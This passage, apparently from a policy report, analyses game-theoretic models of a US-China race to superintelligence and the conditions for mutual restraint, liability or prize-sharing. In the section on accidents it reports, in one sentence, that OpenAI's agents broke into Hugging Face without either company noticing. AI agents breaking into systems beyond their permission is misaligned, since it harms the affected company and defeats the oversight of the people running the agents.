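U would also prefer mutual restraint (60) to the race it gets (47.5), so it might sign a halt willingly. But once it had signed, U would expect to gain 30 by breaking the agreement while A kept it. A penalty worth more than 30 could keep U in the agreement even if its view of AI did not change.

U does not have to become as worried as A. If *q* is the perceived chance of catastrophe when one state races, racing alone is worth 100 − 1,000*q*, which is less than 60 once *q* is above 4%. Above that level U would be in a trust dilemma as well, and the two states could settle on restraint. (Above about 12%, a state would rather stop alone than join a race.)

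U's choice also depends on how it values the outcomes. If it kept its 1% estimate but counted catastrophe as −4,000 instead of −900, it would narrowly prefer mutual restraint. It would also prefer restraint if it valued winning at less than about 70. Fearon's doubts about the military benefits of winning could therefore encourage restraint as much as a warning about loss of control, at least with a government that finds the warning far-fetched.

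The example assumes that A knows U will race. With these payoffs, A would hold back if it thought there was even an 11% chance that U would too, because by holding back A loses little if U races and gains a lot if U does not. A therefore races only when it is nearly certain that U will, but it can be wrong about that. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely believed. If so, both states could end up racing even though neither was determined to at first.

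The chance that at least one state underestimates the danger rises with the number of states. Suppose five states could each build superintelligence, and each has a one-in-five chance of misjudging the danger badly enough to race. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one races is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Rendall and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome for everyone. Real governments read many of the same reports, so their mistakes are probably correlated, which would make 67% too high. But the actors need not be states. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite counted 72 projects in 37 countries working towards human-level general AI, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

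### RAND's model: two states with the same beliefs

Abraham and colleagues at RAND built one of the simplest formal models of the race. In it, two countries choose at the same time how to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. Each picks either a baseline approach or an accelerated one that involves less effort to reduce risk.

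In this model, exactly one of two countries gets AGI. It receives *F*, and the other receives a smaller *S*. If both choose the same approach, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the risk of misuse, war between great powers or loss of control.

Suppose the rival sticks to the baseline. A country that does the same can expect 0.5*F* + 0.5*S*. If it accelerates, it can expect (1 − *x*)*F* + *xS* − *c*. Accelerating is better when

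(0.5 − *x*)(*F* − *S*) > *c*.

The left side is the extra chance of coming first, multiplied by how much better it is to be first than second. If this exceeds the expected loss, *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as the trust dilemma. If the winner gets 100, the loser gets 20 and *x* is 20%, the left side is 0.3 × 80 = 24. A 1% chance of losing 900 makes *c* 9, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, while a 10% chance makes *c* 90 and puts them in a trust dilemma.

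In this model, no country slows down alone. The danger is the same whether one country races or both do, so a country that holds back while its rival races faces the full danger and will probably lose the race too. The model may overstate the case for joining a race, because a second racer could well increase the danger, as it does in the worked example. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this would change the game.

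A second version of the model has many rounds. In each round there is a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive, and the countries then earn ordinary returns from the AI they already have. Let *G* be what a country earns in a round when both use the baseline approach, and *H* what it earns by accelerating alone. If each country chooses one approach and sticks to it until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

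((1 − *p*) / *p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*F* − *S*) − *c*] < *G* − *H*.

With the figures above and *c* at 9, the part in square brackets is 15. Restraint then holds as long as *G* exceeds *H* by about 1.7 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, or by 15 if the chance is 50%. Restraint is easier to sustain while AGI seems far off, but it still requires careful development to earn more in the meantime than racing alone, which is doubtful when customers will pay extra for the most capable model.

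Restraint is easier to sustain if countries can react to each other. Each could promise to use the baseline approach as long as the other did, and to accelerate permanently if the other cheated. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, this threat is enough to sustain restraint if both countries do better under mutual restraint than in a mutual race. The threat works only if each country can detect the other's cheating.

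Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and perceive the risks and rewards in the same way, which they list as a limitation of their model. The model therefore leaves out the problem that U and A have. If one country puts *c* at 9 and the other at 90, then under the same formulas the first country accelerates whatever happens and the second follows it. Abraham and colleagues do not work out this case, but they conclude that the incentives will favour acceleration until there are ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks.

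The baseline countries in this model also keep building AGI, so the model applies more directly to a slowdown like Plan A than to MIRI's halt.

### A model in which stopping can pay

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, set out to show that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interests. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, the campaigning organisation behind the 2025 statement against superintelligence. Their model has two states, a leader and a follower, each of which either races or stops. Four variables determine what they do:

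- The capability gap (Δ) is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage (*W*) runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (*C*) is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good it would be to win safely. A *C* of 9 means nine times as bad as winning is good.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) is how unsure the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence, or whether anyone can.

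If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. If a state that stopped wins, there is none. Racing raises a state's chance of winning, but less so when σ is high, because a small gain in speed then counts for less. If its rival stops, a state also does better to stop when

*C* > *W*(1 − *P*)(1 − e⁻ᴮ) / *r* − 1.

Here *P* is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, *r* is the 15% risk, and *B*, which equals *r*/σ, is the speed gained by racing. A similar formula gives the cost at which a state would stop even if its rival raced. Together the formulas produce four "strategic worlds". The examples in this table apply the formulas with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1.

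| World | What the states do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Equal states, *C* below 1.6 |
| Trust | Both stop or both race, depending on what they expect of each other | Equal states, *C* between 1.6 and 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both stop | Equal states, *C* above 8.9 |
| Subversion | The leader stops and the follower races | A leader with an 88% chance of winning, *C* between 1.4 and 3.6 |

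Subversion arises because the leader will probably win even if it is careful, while the follower sees racing as its only real chance. If the United States is the leader, this is a reason not to expect China to copy an American halt. But the model treats the gap between the two as fixed and leaves out Kokotajlo's point that an American halt would slow China down too.

Greater uncertainty and a smaller advantage for the winner each make stopping more attractive. For equal states, doubling the uncertainty, σ, from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the first limit from 1.6 to about 0.8 and the second from 8.9 to about 2.2. Keeping σ at 0.1 and cutting the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers the limits to about 0.8 and 5.9.

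These results depend heavily on the 15%. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, whose median forecast for human extinction is often around 5%. In the 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues also use, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction. Respondents to an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. These figures make 15% a reasonable guess, but it isn't calculated from them, and they reflect the opinions of researchers rather than governments.

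Suppose a state gains the same speed from racing but thinks the risk is 1% instead of 15%. Under the formula, if it is equal to its rival and the rival stops, it will stop too only if *C* is above 38, compared with 1.6 when the risk is 15%. A catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good would therefore be enough to stop two equal states that believed the risk was 15%, whatever each expected the other to do, but not a state that believed it was 1%. Roussel and colleagues treat the danger as an objective fact that both states share and leave differing beliefs to future work, although they also say that states act on perceptions rather than reality.

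The model supports slow, careful development more than it supports a halt, because a state that "stops" in the model can still win. It develops superintelligence more slowly and with perfect safety, so when both states stop, one eventually gets the prize at no risk. Under a halt of the kind MIRI proposes, neither state would get the prize for decades. If such a halt were worth nothing to either state, and losing were also worth nothing, *C* would have to be above 5.7, rather than 1.6, before a state preferred the halt to racing alone.

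### Would understanding be enough?

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online material for a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, begins with the answer "Not if they understand the threat." MIRI believes that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, including its builders. A leader who understood this would have no reason to race. Even North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons, has not used them, because its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear war.

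MIRI also concedes that a state might be reckless enough to race if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. In the worked example, a state that saw a 5% danger would already prefer mutual restraint, by 60 to 50, but it would race if it thought winning was worth 150 instead of 100. So MIRI does not reject the argument that states act on the danger they perceive, but it thinks that governments can come to see the danger and that the case for it is not hard to follow.

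MIRI wants governments to accept that advanced AI development would almost certainly lead to human extinction, which most experts do not believe. An official who had carefully read the surveys of AI researchers might put the chance of extinction at 5%, and would be well informed by any ordinary standard. However, governments do not need to share MIRI's near-certainty, because 5% is already above the 4% threshold in the worked example, but a president might still not believe the surveys.

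The comparison with North Korea supports MIRI's argument less than it seems to, because a halt has to stop states from building advanced AI. Knowing what nuclear weapons do has kept North Korea from using them, but it did not keep the country from building them.

MIRI proposes that if a leader never sees the danger, a coalition of alarmed powers would monitor everyone and use force if necessary. This would make racing less attractive to the unconvinced state, even if it still saw no danger. It is disputed whether states that do see the danger would stop, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which they would not.

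### What could change a government's mind?

Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, a government would need evidence about four times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not to raise its estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 4%. Evidence one and a half times as likely would raise the estimate to only 1.5%.

Warnings from AI companies are probably closer to the weaker kind. A company might issue them because it is frightened, but also to make its product sound powerful or to get rules that burden smaller competitors. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September 2026 that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A warning should count for more when the speaker gives something up to make it. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms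 not doing enough* reports that a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned that month over the danger of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%.

A long run without accidents makes a state less likely to see the danger. Rendall and colleagues point out that decades without nuclear war have led governments to behave as if deterrence will work forever, and they expect apparent success in aligning AI to have a similar effect. Each new model that causes no disaster will look like evidence that the warnings were wrong. If the danger begins only once AI is more capable than people, the safety of earlier models is very weak evidence about it, but a government has no other track record to judge by.

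#### Public opinion

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. They point to open letters, polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and new government institutes for AI safety. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025, so government action has been easier to reverse than they suggest.

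Their case on American public opinion is stronger. In a 2023 YouGov poll they cite, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The questions differed, so the real increase may be smaller than 30 points.

Most Americans also want AI to develop more slowly. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC found in October 2026 that 64% think AI is developing too fast and 8% too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said safe development mattered more and 23% said staying ahead of the rest of the world did. But in the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and only 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate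 its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found more support for slowing AI than for stopping it.

People also worry more about the misuse of AI than about loss of control. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. In a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure systems and 33% a high risk of human extinction. A government could respond to most of these voters with laws against misuse. The party in power also has less alarmed supporters, since 24% of Republicans see a high risk of extinction, compared with 40% of Democrats.

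Fear of AI may even increase support for some kinds of racing. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, found that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. One possible reason is that people who think AI is dangerous also worry about what adversaries will do with it. Another is that people who call AI risky may just mean that it is important.

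More than 85% of respondents in China see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with fewer than 45% in the United States, according to Stanford University figures. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab who quotes these figures in *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems*, argues that this optimism can hide fear. More than 24 million workers in China's state sector had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, and she says people learned from such upheavals that adapting was the only response allowed. But the fear she describes is about jobs, so even if Chinese respondents spoke freely, their answers might not give Beijing a reason to worry about losing control of AI.

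#### Accidents

A serious accident might do more than any survey to make a state see the danger. On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government told nobody abroad. Two days later, radiation set off alarms at the Forsmark plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Swedish officials started asking questions, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening.

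On September 26, five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which came into force a month later. It requires a state to tell other countries promptly about an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across a border, including when and where it happened. The agency had published voluntary guidelines on the subject the year before, which gave negotiators a starting point.

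The convention does not limit how many reactors a country may build or how it must design them. States did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports instead of on international inspections. Domestic responses varied widely. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987 and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990, while France kept building them. The Soviet Union restarted Chernobyl's three undamaged reactors by the end of 1987, and the last one ran until 2000.

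One reason for the difference was that governments could blame the accident on another country's failings. Western officials pointed out that the Soviet reactor lacked the kind of containment building that most Western reactors had. Beijing could similarly treat an accident at an American AI company as proof of what happens when a state fails to control its companies, and Washington could treat a Chinese accident as a reason to stay ahead.

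An AI accident may be harder to notice than a nuclear one. Swedish instruments detected the radiation from Chernobyl, so the Soviet government could not hide it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, neither company knew at first. Two months after the break-in became public, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Like the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, it covers warnings and does not restrict development.

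## Would states that do see the danger still race?

Researchers who have modelled the choice disagree about whether two governments would stop racing if both accepted that superintelligence could kill everyone. Some argue that a race this dangerous is a trust dilemma, in which each state will hold back if it expects the other to do so too. David Tan, a finance researcher, argues that a catastrophe that would hit both states equally does not affect either one's decision, so even an enormous danger does not deter them.

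### Why a dangerous race may be a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine the case for an American race to superintelligence through a crash programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Supporters of the race assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and infer three dangers from them.

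One danger of racing is war. A state that expects to end up at its rival's mercy has reason to attack the rival's data centres before the project is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles in the hope of keeping the war small. The United States could avoid this danger if China did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no need to race. It could try to hide the project, but the project would probably be too big. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be very close and leave no time to spare for safety. China would have more reason to attack if it could not steal the American models, and if it could, the United States would lose its lead.

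Another danger is loss of control. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the state that built it. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress, so a decisive advantage would require a very fast jump in capability, which would leave the least time to work out how to control the system.

The last is concentration of power. The few people in charge of a superintelligence could overpower the courts and elected bodies of their own country, so an American victory in the race might end American democracy, even if protecting it was the reason for racing.

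Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would much rather hold back together than race. These are their illustrative payoffs, with A's first. (Their own table appears to list B's first.)

| Katzke and Futerman | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Roussel and colleagues credit their paper with helping to shift the debate away from the prisoner's dilemma. With these numbers, state A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that state B will too. Katzke and Futerman therefore think an agreement could work even if verification were far from perfect.

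However, this low threshold depends on the table's numbers, in which A loses only one point by holding back alone instead of racing. Yet Katzke and Futerman's own premise is that falling under a rival's power is one of the worst things that can happen to a state. A larger loss would raise the threshold sharply, as in the first trust dilemma above, where it reached 91%.

They also describe a scenario in which a state sees the danger and races anyway. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It also regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction. If the US government cares only about survival, it will build superintelligence because that carries the lower risk. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10% would reverse the decision.

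*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) arrives at the trust dilemma in steps. It starts with the payoffs as a supporter of racing sees them, then changes them one at a time. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| Step in the argument | Neither races | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
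| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The winner may not dominate the loser | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Trust dilemma |

Their main reason for the second row is lost time. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Safety tests also become less useful, because a developer that finds a dangerous fault cannot stop without falling behind. And addressing many of the dangers, such as misuse or war, requires laws and international agreements, which governments cannot speed up at will.

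In this table, the benefits of cooperation and doubts about the prize turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, but greater danger alone does not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum may be understating their case, however, because they lower only the payoff for a mutual race, and a state that races alone cuts corners too. For state A in the earlier example, a 10% chance of catastrophe cut the value of racing alone from 100 to 0, enough to make restraint the best reply to restraint.

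In every row of the table, a state that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, partly because extinction may be far worse than defeat. They also consider such certainty unrealistic. Tan's model addresses the question they leave open.

### A catastrophe that cancels out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan imagines two states that are each able to deploy AGI. The first to do so is the leader and the other is the follower. The model has five main quantities:

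- *V* is the value of an AGI that works as intended.
- *I* is what the leader spends to deploy it.
- π is the chance that the AGI is aligned.
- *D* is the cost of a catastrophe to each state.
- *S* is the follower's share of *V*.

The two states can then expect:

Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so *D* cancels when the state compares the two. Leading is better whenever *V* is greater than *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)π], however large *D* is.

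Suppose the AGI has a 90% chance of being aligned, a catastrophe costs each state 900, deployment costs 10 and the follower gets nothing. Leading is then better than following if *V* is above 11, but the leader expects a net gain only if *V* is above 111. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A state in this region deploys its AGI even though it expects a net loss. If *V* is 100, for instance, leading is worth −10 and following −90. Doubling the cost of catastrophe to 1,800 leaves the lower limit at 11 and raises the upper one to 211, so a worse catastrophe widens the region but does not deter any state from deploying.

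Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In a standoff, a state that decides not to strike first can expect to survive, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive. In the AGI race, a state that waits still suffers if its rival's system goes wrong.

The result is more extreme if each state thinks it is the more careful one. The value of leading then rises by *D* times the difference between the two chances of alignment. If A thinks its own AGI is 90% likely to be aligned and its rival's only 80%, the increase is 900 × 0.1 = 90, which is as much as A expects to gain from the prize when *V* is 100. So the more A fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to build AGI first. Tan sees this reasoning in company leaders such as Elon Musk, who presented his AI company, xAI, as a corrective to less trustworthy competitors.

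Tan therefore expects little from "warning shots", limited disasters that some people hope will frighten governments into cooperating. A warning shot might raise both states' estimates of *D*, but *D* does not affect the choice between leading and following. If each side trusts its own safety measures more than its rival's, it would speed up the race. Tan thinks a warning shot would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs.

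As evidence for the model, Tan notes that the United States and China sped up their work in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. But governments that did not believe the warnings would have done the same, so this does not show that governments race despite seeing the danger.

The model also allows a state only to lead or follow, although both states in the suicide region would prefer that nobody deployed AGI, which would be worth 0 to each. Tan defends this restriction by saying that his model describes a race already under way, while the RAND model describes the choice before the race begins. In the RAND model, enough danger makes mutual restraint stable. Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. But in a trust dilemma, a pause can work even with the same payoffs if it changes what each side expects the other to do.

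### How much danger does the second racer add?

The earlier example of State A shows where the two positions differ. A values winning at 100, mutual restraint at 60, losing at 20 and catastrophe at −900, and it sees a 10% chance of catastrophe if only one state races. The table covers the case where A's rival is racing, and varies only the chance of catastrophe if A races too.

| Chance of catastrophe if both race | Value to A of racing too | Value to A of holding back | A's better reply |
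|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −36 | −72 | Race |
| 13% | −64.8 | −72 | Race |
| 15% | −84 | −72 | Hold back |

The first row matches Tan's assumption that waiting doesn't reduce the chance of catastrophe. Under that assumption, racing is better for A at any chance short of certainty, not just 10%. If the chance is *q* whether one state races or both do, A gains 40 × (1 − *q*) by racing. At 15%, A's own entry adds enough danger to outweigh its chance of winning. Waiting becomes the better choice for A above 13.75%.

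So the catastrophe cancels out only if its chance is the same in both cases. If the chances differ, A has to multiply the difference by the catastrophe's payoff, so the size of the catastrophe matters again. With a payoff of −900, the second racer has to add 3.75 percentage points of risk before A holds back, while at −9,000, 0.4 points would be enough. A worse catastrophe does then deter A from racing, contrary to Tan's result.

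Nobody has measured how much risk a second racer adds. It could add a lot, because a leader with a close competitor has less time for testing, and because two hurried projects could each go wrong. It could add very little if the first superintelligence settles the outcome, because then only the winner's precautions matter, and a second project that never finishes does harm only by making the leader hurry. A second racer that was much more careful than the first might even reduce the danger by winning.

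Even if Tan is right that a second racer adds no danger, A still prefers restraint, by 60 to 0, if its rival holds back. A should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 37.5% likely to do so, compared with about 11% if a second racer raises the danger to 13%. Tan's assumption therefore makes an agreement more dependent on trust, but not impossible. If a second racer raised the danger to 15%, two states with A's views would not need an agreement, because each would hold back whatever the other did.

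### Can the rival still be stopped?

State A can use the table above only if it knows that its rival will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race. In 2025 they did not think a race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many developers let anyone download their best models. Their case that no race had begun is weaker now that Trump has told American companies not to slow down.

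A state that holds back can also try to stop its rival. In a 2025 paper, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each power threatens to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence, with missile strikes as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might delay progress. Sabotage could not stop progress for good, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without huge data centres. It could also start a war if a government wrongly believed that its rival was training a forbidden model at a particular site.

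Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over AI work that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly, but by then the attacker would have little time left. Root (2026) models the contest for RAND in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and finds that both powers sabotage each other in a single round. Adding cumulative dangers such as misalignment to the model could make cooperation possible.

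Tan's model therefore fits the end of a race better than its beginning. When a rival is about to deploy, a government may only be able to lead or follow. Several years earlier, it still has time to negotiate, impose sanctions or offer the rival something in return for restraint.

### How bad is losing?

Tan assumes that the follower's share is close to zero because the winner would dominate the loser in every field. A state that believes this will accept much more danger to avoid losing. This table keeps the other numbers for A and changes only the value of losing.

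| Value of losing to A | Risk the second racer must add before A holds back |
|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3 percentage points |
| 20 | 3.75 points |
| −100 | 10 points |
| −900, the same as catastrophe | 90 points |

In the last row, A joins the race unless doing so would make catastrophe certain. The United States ranks the outcomes this way in Katzke and Futerman's example. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view. Discussing the fear that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, he said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

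#### Would nuclear weapons protect the loser?

In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon claims that no AI, from current systems to superintelligence, could reliably disarm a nuclear power or fully protect against one. If he is right, a country with nuclear weapons could bear to lose the race.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. It would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. An AI could simulate it but would have no real trials to check the simulations against. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its control systems from outside networks and choose its routes at random, which no intelligence could predict without the necessary information. If the winner of the race built a perfect shield against missiles, the loser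 could smuggle bombs into the country, as criminals smuggle drugs.

Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but is too dangerous to invade because it has nuclear weapons. That would still be true if AI made the American economy many times larger. Fearon writes that wars between states without nuclear weapons are like wrestling matches, in which size and skill matter most, while a crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome.

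He does accept that the winner would gain some advantages. Better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, and a large lead in cyberwarfare could make a conventional attack much more effective for a while. His argument would also fail if AI could control people's minds.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can set such limits. They compare people guessing whether a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon replies to this kind of objection that racing would make no sense either if superintelligence could do anything the laws of physics allow, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. Katzke and Futerman give a similar warning about concentration of power.

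Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the winner might need a very large lead. An AI many generations ahead could perhaps overpower its rivals, but one a single generation ahead might not. A very large lead is hard to keep, because rivals can steal models or train their own on a leading model's answers. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the lead could grow fast, but the chance that nobody controlled the result would also grow.

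#### The case that AI could overturn deterrence

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a disarming strike has been infeasible mainly because it costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a defender cannot afford to keep up. If AI did most of the design and engineering, interceptors might cost $100,000 each, and the defender would have the advantage. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware to a tenth by the mid-2030s.

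A country with such a lead could build several huge systems at once. Radar and laser satellites would search for submarines, underwater drones would follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would stop any missiles that survived a first strike. More accurate warheads could be much smaller, so a strike might kill tens of thousands instead of millions, which might make leaders more willing to order one. The weaker country could build more launchers, but each might cost more than the weapon needed to destroy it.

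The loser might also respond too slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If AI greatly accelerated an opponent's research, the opponent might find ways to defeat these weapons faster than the United States could adapt them.

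Pimpale's figures make a tenfold saving look optimistic. At two rocket companies, research, administration and sales account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and components, which Pimpale also expects to become cheaper. Cheaper hardware also does not address Fearon's point about testing, because an attacker with ten times as many satellites would still have only one attempt.

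Fearon's argument is therefore stronger for the next few years, but even a small chance that Pimpale is right can make a government more willing to race. Suppose A values losing at 50 if Fearon is right, but sees a 10% chance that losing would be as bad as extinction. The expected value of losing then falls to −45, and the second racer has to add 7 percentage points of risk before A holds back, instead of 2.3. Sam Winter-Levy said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if nuclear deterrence lasts, it will limit what even a state with far better AI can impose on its rivals, but if AI undermines it, one state could threaten and dominate the others as never before.

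Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike, even if mistaken, could make states quicker to attack in a crisis. Measures that protect nuclear forces, such as better-hidden submarines, could therefore make restraint in AI easier, provided the government that depends on those forces believes the measures work.

### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan's two remedies would change the payoffs so that a state no longer gains by deploying first.

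The first is liability. Before deploying AGI, a developer would deposit a large sum with an independent body, and would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader risks this money, so it does not cancel out. To make the leader as cautious as a planner who cared about both states, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, which is 1,800 in the numerical example, for an AGI worth 100. Tan accepts that nobody could pay this but argues that a smaller deposit would still narrow the suicide region, especially for accidents that people would survive.

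Governments could demand such deposits from companies, but nobody could demand them from the American or Chinese government unless both had first agreed to create a body to hold the money and judge whether their systems were safe. Liability between rival states would therefore have to be part of an agreement rather than a substitute for one. Tan also concedes that a state might willingly give up its deposit if it expected to dominate the world.

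The second remedy is to share the prize. A treaty would give the follower part of what AGI was worth, so that coming second would be less of a disaster. The share needed to close the suicide region is

*S* = (1 − π)*D* / [*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*].

In the example this is 90/190, or about 47%. As the cost of catastrophe rises, the share approaches half.

The winner would have to keep its promise after it had won. If winning brought complete domination, nobody could force it to, so the loser would have little reason to rely on the promise beforehand. If Fearon is right, the loser would keep its nuclear weapons and some bargaining power, which would make the promise easier to believe, but the loser would also need it less. A deal could depend less on promises if the states shared chips and access to AI from the start. In Plan A, for example, China nearly catches up with the United States while the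 agreement is in force.

### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents one of the first formal models of an AI race. In its model, the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities, the greater the danger, even though it might seem that rivals would be more careful if they knew how far ahead or behind they were.

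A simple case with two teams shows why. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, and each team chooses a safety level, also between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because safety work slows it down. The team with the higher score wins, and its AI is safe with a probability equal to its safety level. The loser gets nothing.

If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team chooses a safety level equal to its lead, because with any more safety the weaker team could overtake it by taking fewer precautions. Two evenly matched teams would therefore take almost no precautions. The teams' capabilities are random numbers with an average gap of one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%.

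Later work showed that this result holds only in some cases. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found that teams may compete less hard when they learn that the gap between them is wide, but may cut corners when they learn that it is small. Which effect is stronger depends on how much a small lead improves the chance of winning.

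Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the states while neither is close to AGI. Near the end of the race, however, the weaker state may learn from monitoring that it is about to lose and rush out an unsafe system.

All three models cover what rivals know about each other's progress while they are still racing. Under a halt, a state would mainly need to know whether the other side had stopped.

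## How does getting a treaty signed differ from making it work?

Even if the American and Chinese governments both wanted to halt advanced AI development, an agreement between them could fail at several points after their leaders signed it.

### From signature to effect

A government that signs a major treaty accepts the text and usually agrees to seek approval for it at home. The state binds itself later, when it ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in its legislature. After ratification come compliance, which means that states do what the treaty requires, and effectiveness, which means that their compliance prevents the harm the treaty is meant to prevent.

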